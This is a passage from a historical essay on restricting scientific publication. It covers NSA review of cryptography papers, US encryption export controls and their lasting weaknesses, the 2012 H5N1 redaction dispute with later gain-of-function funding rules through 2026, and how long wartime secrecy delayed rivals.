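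None of the outside members had a security clearance for the work. The NSA's counsel asked them to take on faith, for the time being, that public research on codes could sometimes endanger the country. In May 1980 they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether they wanted one. The House committee found that they still had not received, months afterwards, the Justice Department's opinion that the existing restraint was unconstitutional. They were therefore negotiating without either the secret evidence for restraint or the best legal argument against it.

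The group rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which topics it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
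5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

The fourth step gave outsiders a majority over the agency's nominees, and the fifth meant that the agency could not enforce a biased decision.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from practical knowledge in this field, because a programmer could quickly turn a theoretical procedure into a working encryption machine. He also feared that voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the country needed controls.

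By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two, and settled both to the authors' satisfaction. Since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, many researchers must have cooperated. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers that researchers had already sent to journals. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the scheme, because cryptography was unusual in having only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another, and an agency expert enough to judge their work.

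Later accounts of the scheme disagree. Pierce judged in 1984 that it had already failed. The National Research Council's history found it still in effect in 1996, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. *Stopping Science* (Banisar 1999), a critical account by a privacy lawyer, says that almost nobody without ties to the NSA still submitted papers. Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied. Most likely, nobody formally ended it and researchers gradually stopped taking part. As companies and foreigners entered the field, a promise among American academics covered less and less of the research.

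### The Corson report and the directive of 1985

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, that examined the wider issue of Soviet access to American research. The panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. It concluded that security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. So the benefits lost under premise 5 include some of the security that the restriction is meant to provide.

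The panel would have allowed limited restrictions in a few grey areas. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to use, have a direct military application or involve production techniques, and give the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon. In addition, either the United States had to be the only source of the knowledge, or the other countries that had it had to be friendly and guard it equally well. This last condition resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's test of counterfactual possession.

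In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 on federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. If national security required control over such research, the government was to classify it. Otherwise agencies could not restrict its conduct or publication, except where a statute allowed them to. Agencies also had to consider classification before awarding a grant, when researchers could still turn down the money, as Adleman had wanted to do. But because of the exception for statutes, the arms-export law could still apply, and the next disputes were about software.

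### The 40-bit limit

Americans could use any cipher at home, but they generally needed a State Department licence to sell encryption abroad, because it was on the US Munitions List alongside weapons. The NSA advised the department on these licences, and in 1992 it agreed with software companies on quick approval for certain ciphers with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one halfway through. The table shows how long a full search would take at about 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000.

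| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at the 1998 machine's speed | Public demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Eight days in August 1995; three and a half hours in January 1997 |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | 9 days | About three months, ending in June 1997; 56 hours in July 1998; 22 hours in January 1999 |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years | None |

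The 56-bit keys belonged to the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and which banks also used. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA had wanted 48-bit keys and IBM, which designed the cipher, had wanted 64-bit keys, so they compromised on 56. NSA experts also strengthened the cipher against a method of attack that they and IBM kept secret. Inman later said that the agency had sought protection strong enough to keep out a company's competitors, but not a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

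Such a compromise needs constant adjustment because computers keep getting faster. In 1992 a 40-bit key offered some protection against an ordinary criminal. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, could find such a key in an afternoon with about 250 workstations. Anyone who relied on the export version of an American product was by then exposed to amateurs as well as the NSA.

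### Books, disks and the courts

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt e-mail. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then anyone with an internet connection could get PGP, so convicting Zimmermann might have deterred others but could not have taken the program out of circulation.

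Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the rules more deliberately. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers. Officials said the book needed no licence. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they ruled that the disk was a munition.

Their reason was that a computer could use the disk directly. Someone with only the book had to type in or scan the code and correct the mistakes. That might stop a casual user, but it was a trivial obstacle for a foreign government, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read. In 1997 even volunteers in Europe overcame it, by scanning a later version of PGP from printed books that its makers had exported legally.

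Karn sued in 1995. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (1995) that courts have no power to review what goes on the Munitions List. A district judge agreed in March 1996 and also rejected Karn's free-speech claim. The government had changed its rules by the time the appeals court heard the case in January 1997, so the court sent it back without settling the matter.

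Two other plaintiffs had more success in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with a paper explaining it. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, as the Justice Department had concluded 18 years earlier. An appeals court upheld the ruling 2–1 in May 1999, then withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. He lost in 1998 because the judge thought code was mainly functional. In April 2000 another appeals court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

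Even then, no court struck down the controls permanently. The government had loosened them again before Junger won, and his case went back for reconsideration under the new rules.

### Why the controls loosened

In May 1996 a National Research Council committee published a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. Thirteen of its sixteen members, unlike the study group of 1980, had obtained security clearances and heard the secret evidence. The committee concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption, and that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. But it recommended relaxing export controls only gradually, starting by making 56-bit products easy to export, because it accepted that the controls still helped intelligence. The study is the best independent check on the NSA's case from this period, and it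 partly supports both sides.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority obtain users' keys. The Clipper chip, proposed in 1993, would also have given officials access to keys, and nearly everyone who formally commented on it objected. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most remaining limits. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to almost any country after a technical review, and people could post public source code if they notified the government.

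The availability of foreign encryption probably did the most to defeat the controls. In 1981 Walling and colleagues had advised that the government restrict only products significantly better than those available abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign government that could buy strong encryption from a Swiss or Israeli firm was hardly worse off if American firms could not sell to it.

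American companies supplied the political pressure because they were losing sales to those foreign firms. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The courts had a narrower effect, because their rulings dealt with source code, conflicted with one another, and did not require the government to let companies sell finished products. The rulings help explain why the rules of 2000 treated public source code so generously, since the government risked losing the Bernstein case altogether.

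Part of the NSA had changed its mind too. Landau finds that during the 1990s the agency moved from delaying civilian encryption to helping secure private networks, and that it supported looser export rules late in the decade. More of the country's important communications now ran through private companies, and to protect them the agency needed the encryption its codebreakers had wanted to hold back.

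### The price of weak ciphers

Banisar thinks the NSA and its allies delayed widespread encryption for more than twenty years. Inman's later recollections make it harder to say how much of that delay the controls caused. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign targets had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Strong systems became available, he said, but few people outside governments wanted them. If so, encryption would have spread slowly even without the controls. But the controls may also have kept demand low, because exporters had little reason to make strong encryption easy to use when they could not sell it abroad.

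Inman also said that he would now act differently and would want to know how quickly the researchers could produce systems that protected companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, which he blamed on weak encryption and poor security outside government. Hellman still thought most of what he had done was right, but he admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego and then found reasons for what he already wanted to do. He came to see this as dangerous through a documentary about the Manhattan Project scientists, who had kept working after Germany's defeat.

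The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules. To comply with those rules, developers in the 1990s had built an "export" mode into the software that secures web connections. It used short keys, including RSA numbers of only 512 bits, and many developers never removed it. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controls part of the network tampers with the opening messages of a connection so that the server falls back to the export mode. The attacker can then factor the 512-bit number within hours, using about $100 of rented computing. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's public site. Two months later researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on short Diffie–Hellman keys.

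The NSA's role in setting standards left people suspicious for even longer. In 2000 the government published a set of elliptic curves, which now underlie many digital signatures on the web. The designers had produced one parameter of each curve by putting a starting number, or seed, through a scrambling function. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Mathematicians already knew of some classes of weak curves, which *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* describes. If the NSA had known of another class, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve in that class.

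Most specialists thought this unlikely. But Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA did put a secret weakness into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available account of the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. He could not remember the exact words, and he died in 2023.

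In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using the company's AI model, Claude, found that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator, which someone at the NSA had started with the time on the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how many choices the NSA would have had if it had tried to rig the curves. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The best-known theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves required about 2⁷⁰. Valsorda still cannot explain why the NSA skipped roughly half of the valid seeds, but choosing which to skip would have given it far too few options to plant a backdoor of this kind.

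No part of the method needed to be secret. If the generator and its starting times had been published with the curves in 2000, anyone could have checked the curves. Valsorda now prefers these curves to Curve25519, which Bernstein designed after his lawsuit, but post-quantum signatures are about to replace both.

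## Redaction and funding rules: gain-of-function research, 2001–2026

Australian scientists accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus and reported it in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001. No rule required the journal's editors to consider whether the result was safe to publish. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations, killing five people, and officials began to worry that biologists were publishing information terrorists could use.

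Journal editors responded in February 2003 with a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They accepted that publishing a paper might occasionally do more harm than good, and said that its authors should then change it or the journal should reject it. They set no criteria and kept the decision for themselves. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, although redaction removes such detail.

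In its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that scientists should review before starting, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or making a vaccine useless. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year. The board has 25 voting experts and non-voting members from 15 federal agencies, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use biology. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu arrived.

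### The H5N1 papers

Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had submitted the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Each group had altered a bird influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and had identified a small set of genetic changes associated with this ability.

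The result settled an open question. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that, until a few years earlier, respected virologists had thought H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. He had already announced his success at an influenza conference, where he called the experiment "stupid". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". After the headlines that followed, it was public knowledge that such a virus was possible, and the board could only protect the details.

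The board had no legal power over either paper, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the government to ask for redaction, under which the journals would print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors.

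Board members explained the recommendation in *Science* the next month, in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They called it unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s. They wrote that a pandemic of this kind would be a catastrophe for which the world was not prepared. They thought that publishing the basic result would alert health officials to the threat, and that withholding the methods would hinder any "person, organization, or government" that wanted to make such a virus.

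### Who would receive the details

The government also promised a secure way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, such as the researchers and health officials who track influenza. This would have kept *D*, the delay to defenders, close to zero.

In 1940 Gregory Breit could offer to send withheld fission papers to selected physicists because there were few of them and nearly all worked in one country. The people watching H5N1 for dangerous changes worked in public health and veterinary laboratories on several continents, under many governments.

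On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to find a practical solution. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then discussed who would qualify to see the redacted details, which organisation would decide, how to send the material, and whether it would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. Some added that redaction would hide little, because both research groups had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

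The meeting's participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and that full publication was better for public health. They wanted the journals to wait until the public had heard the reasons for publishing and experts had reviewed the safety questions.

WHO had another reason to worry about redaction. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of influenza viruses and receive some of the benefits. A country that sent samples abroad but could not see the results would have had good reason to stop sending them. Redacting two papers could therefore have deprived health officials of much of the information they used to spot a pandemic.

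American export law was a further obstacle. It generally exempts published research, so details cut from a paper might have needed a licence before anyone sent them to a foreign health ministry. The US government acknowledged in a footnote to a new policy in March 2012 that restricting publication could have such effects.

### How much redaction would have protected

Fouchier wanted health officials in affected countries to know which genetic changes to look for, so they could "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". The participants in Geneva also expected the papers to help with vaccines.

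This benefit was real but uncertain. The two groups had found different sets of changes, so the virus might well adapt in a third way. The experiments also gave no estimate of how likely such changes were in nature. A list of warning signs helps only if someone sequences viruses from sick birds soon enough to act, which many of the affected countries could not reliably do.

Fouchier argued that terrorists had far easier options than altering a bird flu virus. That is a fair point, but the board was also worried about governments. Redaction could only have stopped people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, who were skilled enough to use the missing details but not to work them out themselves. Because the methods were standard, a skilled virologist could probably have worked out the details, so this group was probably small. Board members could still think it worth denying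 that group the details, given the possible death toll.

Besides the danger of misuse, if the papers appeared in full, honest scientists elsewhere might repeat the experiments and have an accident. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern for the board at first. Redaction guards against such accidents better than it guards against hostile states, since most honest laboratories would not try to reconstruct a method that a journal had withheld.

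### What changed the votes

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

The main change was in the members' understanding of the results. In January they had written that one of the altered viruses remained highly pathogenic. In March, after the authors had added data and clarified their findings, the majority concluded that neither manuscript seemed to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority no longer thought the papers would allow anyone to cause harm in the near term.

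So the unanimous advice given in December was based partly on incomplete information about the experiments. As with botulinum toxin H, a few people had judged the danger before most experts could examine the evidence.

New information from the field also made the papers look more useful for surveillance. And the majority feared that other countries would cooperate less because they would think the United States was hiding information that could protect them.

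Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, gave a blunter explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*: the members "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending out the redacted details and no agency would take on the job. This may explain why the majority gave up on redaction altogether, but it cannot explain why six members still opposed Fouchier's paper after accepting Kawaoka's. The missing system affected both papers equally, so those members must have seen a difference between the papers themselves.

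Michael Osterholm, one of the six, later complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this outcome. NIH rejected the charge, but it had an interest in the outcome because it had paid for both experiments and ran the board's office. The National Security Agency had a similar interest when it reviewed papers on codes.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Neither journal ever printed a redacted version.

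### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed an export licence. European Union law requires one for sending certain goods and technology outside the Union, including technical information about listed pathogens. *Science* is an American journal, so the Dutch government said he needed a licence before sending it his final manuscript. At first he said he would publish without one, but breaking the law could have meant prison, so he applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence that month.

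Erasmus Medical Center then asked a court to rule that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The law exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the centre claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It held that the research had a practical aim, and that Fouchier had produced something new by selecting and combining known methods. The familiarity of the methods had been an argument for publication in Geneva, but it did not exempt the work from licensing. European virologists protested that, by this reasoning, much ordinary research on infectious disease would need a licence.

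In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds and did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish work like Fouchier's.

The American dispute over encryption had already shown that export licences work poorly for publications, because an article has no single buyer for officials to investigate. The Dutch government also had to decide after the experiment had ended, the result was famous, and an American board had recommended publication.

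### From papers to experiments

Board members had suggested that scientists voluntarily stop publicising such results for a while. On 20 January 2012, while the board was discussing what to print, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, instead announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause several times and ended it after a year. By then, three leading researchers had called for work to resume because the conditions for it were in place in some countries and nearly in place in others.

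The moratorium held, partly because few laboratories did this work and NIH and other American agencies joined in. The researchers had also promised only to wait and had never conceded that the experiments were wrong.

In March 2012 the government told federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for any of seven effects, such as increased transmissibility or resistance to treatment. If an agency could not reduce the risk enough in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research in line with Reagan's 1985 directive, or withhold funding. This policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments from the start. But Epstein points out that it treated research that might cause a pandemic no more strictly than research with much smaller risks.

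In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a stricter framework for experiments that would make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It would pay for one only if the proposal met seven criteria:

1. The virus could arise through natural evolution.
2. The scientific question matters greatly for public health.
3. No safer method could answer it.
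4. The researchers can manage the risk of accidents.
5. They can manage the risk of theft and misuse.
6. They expect to share the results widely.
7. The type of funding allows proper oversight.

Epstein considers the first criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise in nature, learning to fight it has little value, and the laboratory that makes it is the most likely source of an outbreak. The sixth criterion is the most striking for the history of secrecy, because it made openness a condition of funding barely a year after the government had asked two journals to withhold details. The department would now refuse to fund an experiment that was too dangerous to publish.

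Accidents soon shifted attention further towards laboratories. In 2014 American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild influenza virus with H5N1. None involved gain-of-function research, but all happened in laboratories that should have been among the safest in the country.

Scientists disagreed. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer approaches. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess in advance because its results were often unexpected.

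In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. An agency head could make an exception for work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The government commissioned a risk–benefit analysis from a contractor, held two international symposia and asked NSABB for recommendations.

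The pause ended in December 2017, when the department adopted a broader framework under which its own committee would review research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before the department funded it. In 2018 the department approved new work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, the results of which would be open. The public learned of the approvals only in February 2019, and critics objected that the committee's members and reasoning were secret.

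The table shows how each set of rules would have treated a proposal for the H5N1 experiments.

| Rule | What it covers | Consequence for the H5N1 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | 15 agents and seven effects | Review by the funding agency, which could require changes or refuse |
| February 2013 framework | H5N1 made transmissible through the air between mammals | Review by the department against seven criteria |
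| October 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible | No new money without an urgent exception |
| December 2017 framework | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Review by a department committee |
| May 2024 policy | Dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | High-level review, with benefits that justify the risk |
| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent, with seven outcomes and serious social consequences | No federal money |

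The 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens. Epstein criticises it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle and so allowing an agency, in theory, to fund the creation of a pathogen that would otherwise never have threatened anyone. NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and, in the meantime, to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research".

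In May NIH announced its first steps in an *Implementation Update* (2025). A second update in June covered terminating or suspending projects. The replacement policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The rule in late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. In the statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition. The ban applies to research that could have serious consequences for society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes.

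Those seven outcomes come almost word for word from the March 2012 policy, where they applied to 15 listed agents and led to a review. They now apply to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, and they lead to a ban. The current policy also bans funding for research in countries the government lists as a concern and for making "mirror organisms", which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

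Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the ban. If it might, their institution assesses it, and a single independent, government-wide body then advises the funding agency. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was harmless. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

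The ban starts at a "substantial risk", while research that only "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes remains eligible after review. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" but gives no number for this or for "substantial risk". Reviewers are also supposed to weigh the value for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but have no guidance on how much value would be enough.

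Some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will make matters more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, the Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks and that the government should fund safer laboratories and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

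The 2025 suspension gives some idea of how much research such rules can disrupt. The rules were written with a flu pandemic in mind but mostly affected other work. Huxiu reports that the suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Some antibody research also stopped.

The new system was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish their guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that work NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until both exist. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, *Immediate*, which includes a notice of 16 November, still describes those projects as paused pending NIH's own requirements. Researchers whose work might be permissible therefore had no procedure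 for getting it approved 18 months after the executive order.

The policy changes little about publication. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work. Journal editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous experiments, which is roughly what they had volunteered to do in 2003. But a funder can require researchers to limit how they share information, or to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The definition of serious social consequences also includes an information hazard, so an agency can refuse to fund an experiment because of what others might learn from it.

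Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. This makes sense if the main fear is an accident, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but less sense if the fear is misuse, because the design may be the hardest part for an attacker to work out. The White House has promised to set up a group of officials to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

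### Deciding before the work is done

NSABB concluded in March 2012 that scientists should identify dual-use problems early, not when a paper is ready to publish. The H5N1 case supports this. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses were in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and the researchers' careers depended on publishing. Redaction could not have prevented an accident with viruses that already existed. If a funder refuses a proposal, there is no virus to escape and no need for an international system to share redacted details.

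But a funder has less information than an editor. The board changed its mind in 2012 because it could examine the data and found them less alarming than it had thought. A committee that rejects a proposal never gets such data. Excessive caution is therefore hard to detect: if a suspended tuberculosis project would have led to a better drug, patients won't know they missed it.

The ban also does not cover companies or foundations that pay for their own experiments, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy encourages them to stop it without requiring them to. In 2022 Boston University researchers described a coronavirus they had altered in the laboratory. NIH officials said they should have heard about the experiments beforehand,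 and the university replied that it had paid for them itself.

Other countries set their own rules. In May 2013, soon after the moratorium ended, a Chinese team in Harbin reported hybrid bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between guinea pigs. The new American criteria did not apply to this work. The 2026 policy encourages a worldwide halt, but the United States can withhold only its own money. Ending American grants to foreign laboratories also removes a source of influence over them, because they no longer have to meet the conditions attached to the grants.

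Early review is weakest when nobody expects the dangerous result. The Australian mousepox team would probably have told any committee, in good faith, that its experiment posed little danger to people. In 2021 NIH disclosed that, in an experiment it had funded in Wuhan, mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus had become sicker than those infected with the original. NIH had decided in advance that the 2017 framework did not apply, and it described the outcome as unexpected. It also said EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that held the grant, had failed to report the result promptly, but EcoHealth said it had reported it in 2018. According to NIH, the viruses were too distantly related to the covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

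The 2026 policy is meant to close this gap. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. They can lose their funding for failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as for hiding one, which gives cautious scientists a reason to avoid any experiment that might surprise them. After the work stops, someone still has to decide whether to publish what the team has already learned.

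## How long secrecy delays others

Researchers who withhold a result gain only the time until someone else discovers it, steals it or manages without it. The earlier calculation called this delay *L*, and premise 3 assumes that it is long enough to matter. Historians can estimate *L* in a few cases because they know when one group made a discovery in secret and when outsiders reached it. In those cases, the delay ranges from a few months to about sixteen years.

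### The graphite measurement

In 1940 Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. That April, Fermi and Herbert Anderson put the value at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for graphite to work as a moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, put it at about 7.5 and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German physicists concentrated on heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

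Weart thought that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He added that Soviet, French and British physicists also neglected graphite at first, so keeping the figure secret may have held back America's future allies as well as Germany.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute the idea that one bad measurement misled the Germans. They recalculated both sides' figures from the wartime reports using modern data and found that the German graphite really was worse. Its neutron absorption cross-section was about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942 and 3.2 for pure carbon. Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe looked for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash, but boron escapes during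 burning. Fermi had run the same test on American graphite about two weeks earlier and could not explain his missing boron either.

In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, reported boron in the type of graphite that Bothe had used. In its February 1942 review of the programme, the German Army acknowledged the boron but described purer carbon as practically impossible to make. American manufacturers made it using an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. German manufacturers had lost their supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of coke too.

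If Park and colleagues are right, Bothe would have learned from the Columbia figure that his sample was at fault, but he would still have lacked a better one. He apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, so Germany's own secrecy may have done as much damage as Columbia's.

Weart's view still has some merit. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 in 1939, so an American measurement of the same value would have supported him against Bothe while the Army was still backing the work. The match was partly luck, since Fermi's graphite was impure and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

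Secrecy did much less to delay the idea of the reactor. According to Weart's list of unpublished discoveries, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator. They had read the same papers on fission in the spring of 1939.

### Silence as a signal

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, found that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) writes that Flerov noticed in particular that nobody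 was citing his own discovery. Flerov concluded that the Americans must be working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

American physicists had been hiding their results for about two years when the absence of their papers revealed that the work existed, though not how to build a bomb. Flerov's letter was only one of several warnings. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already cited published papers, most of them foreign, to argue for military work. The British official John Cairncross was passing secret documents to Moscow from 1941, according to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, published on a website about the history of espionage.

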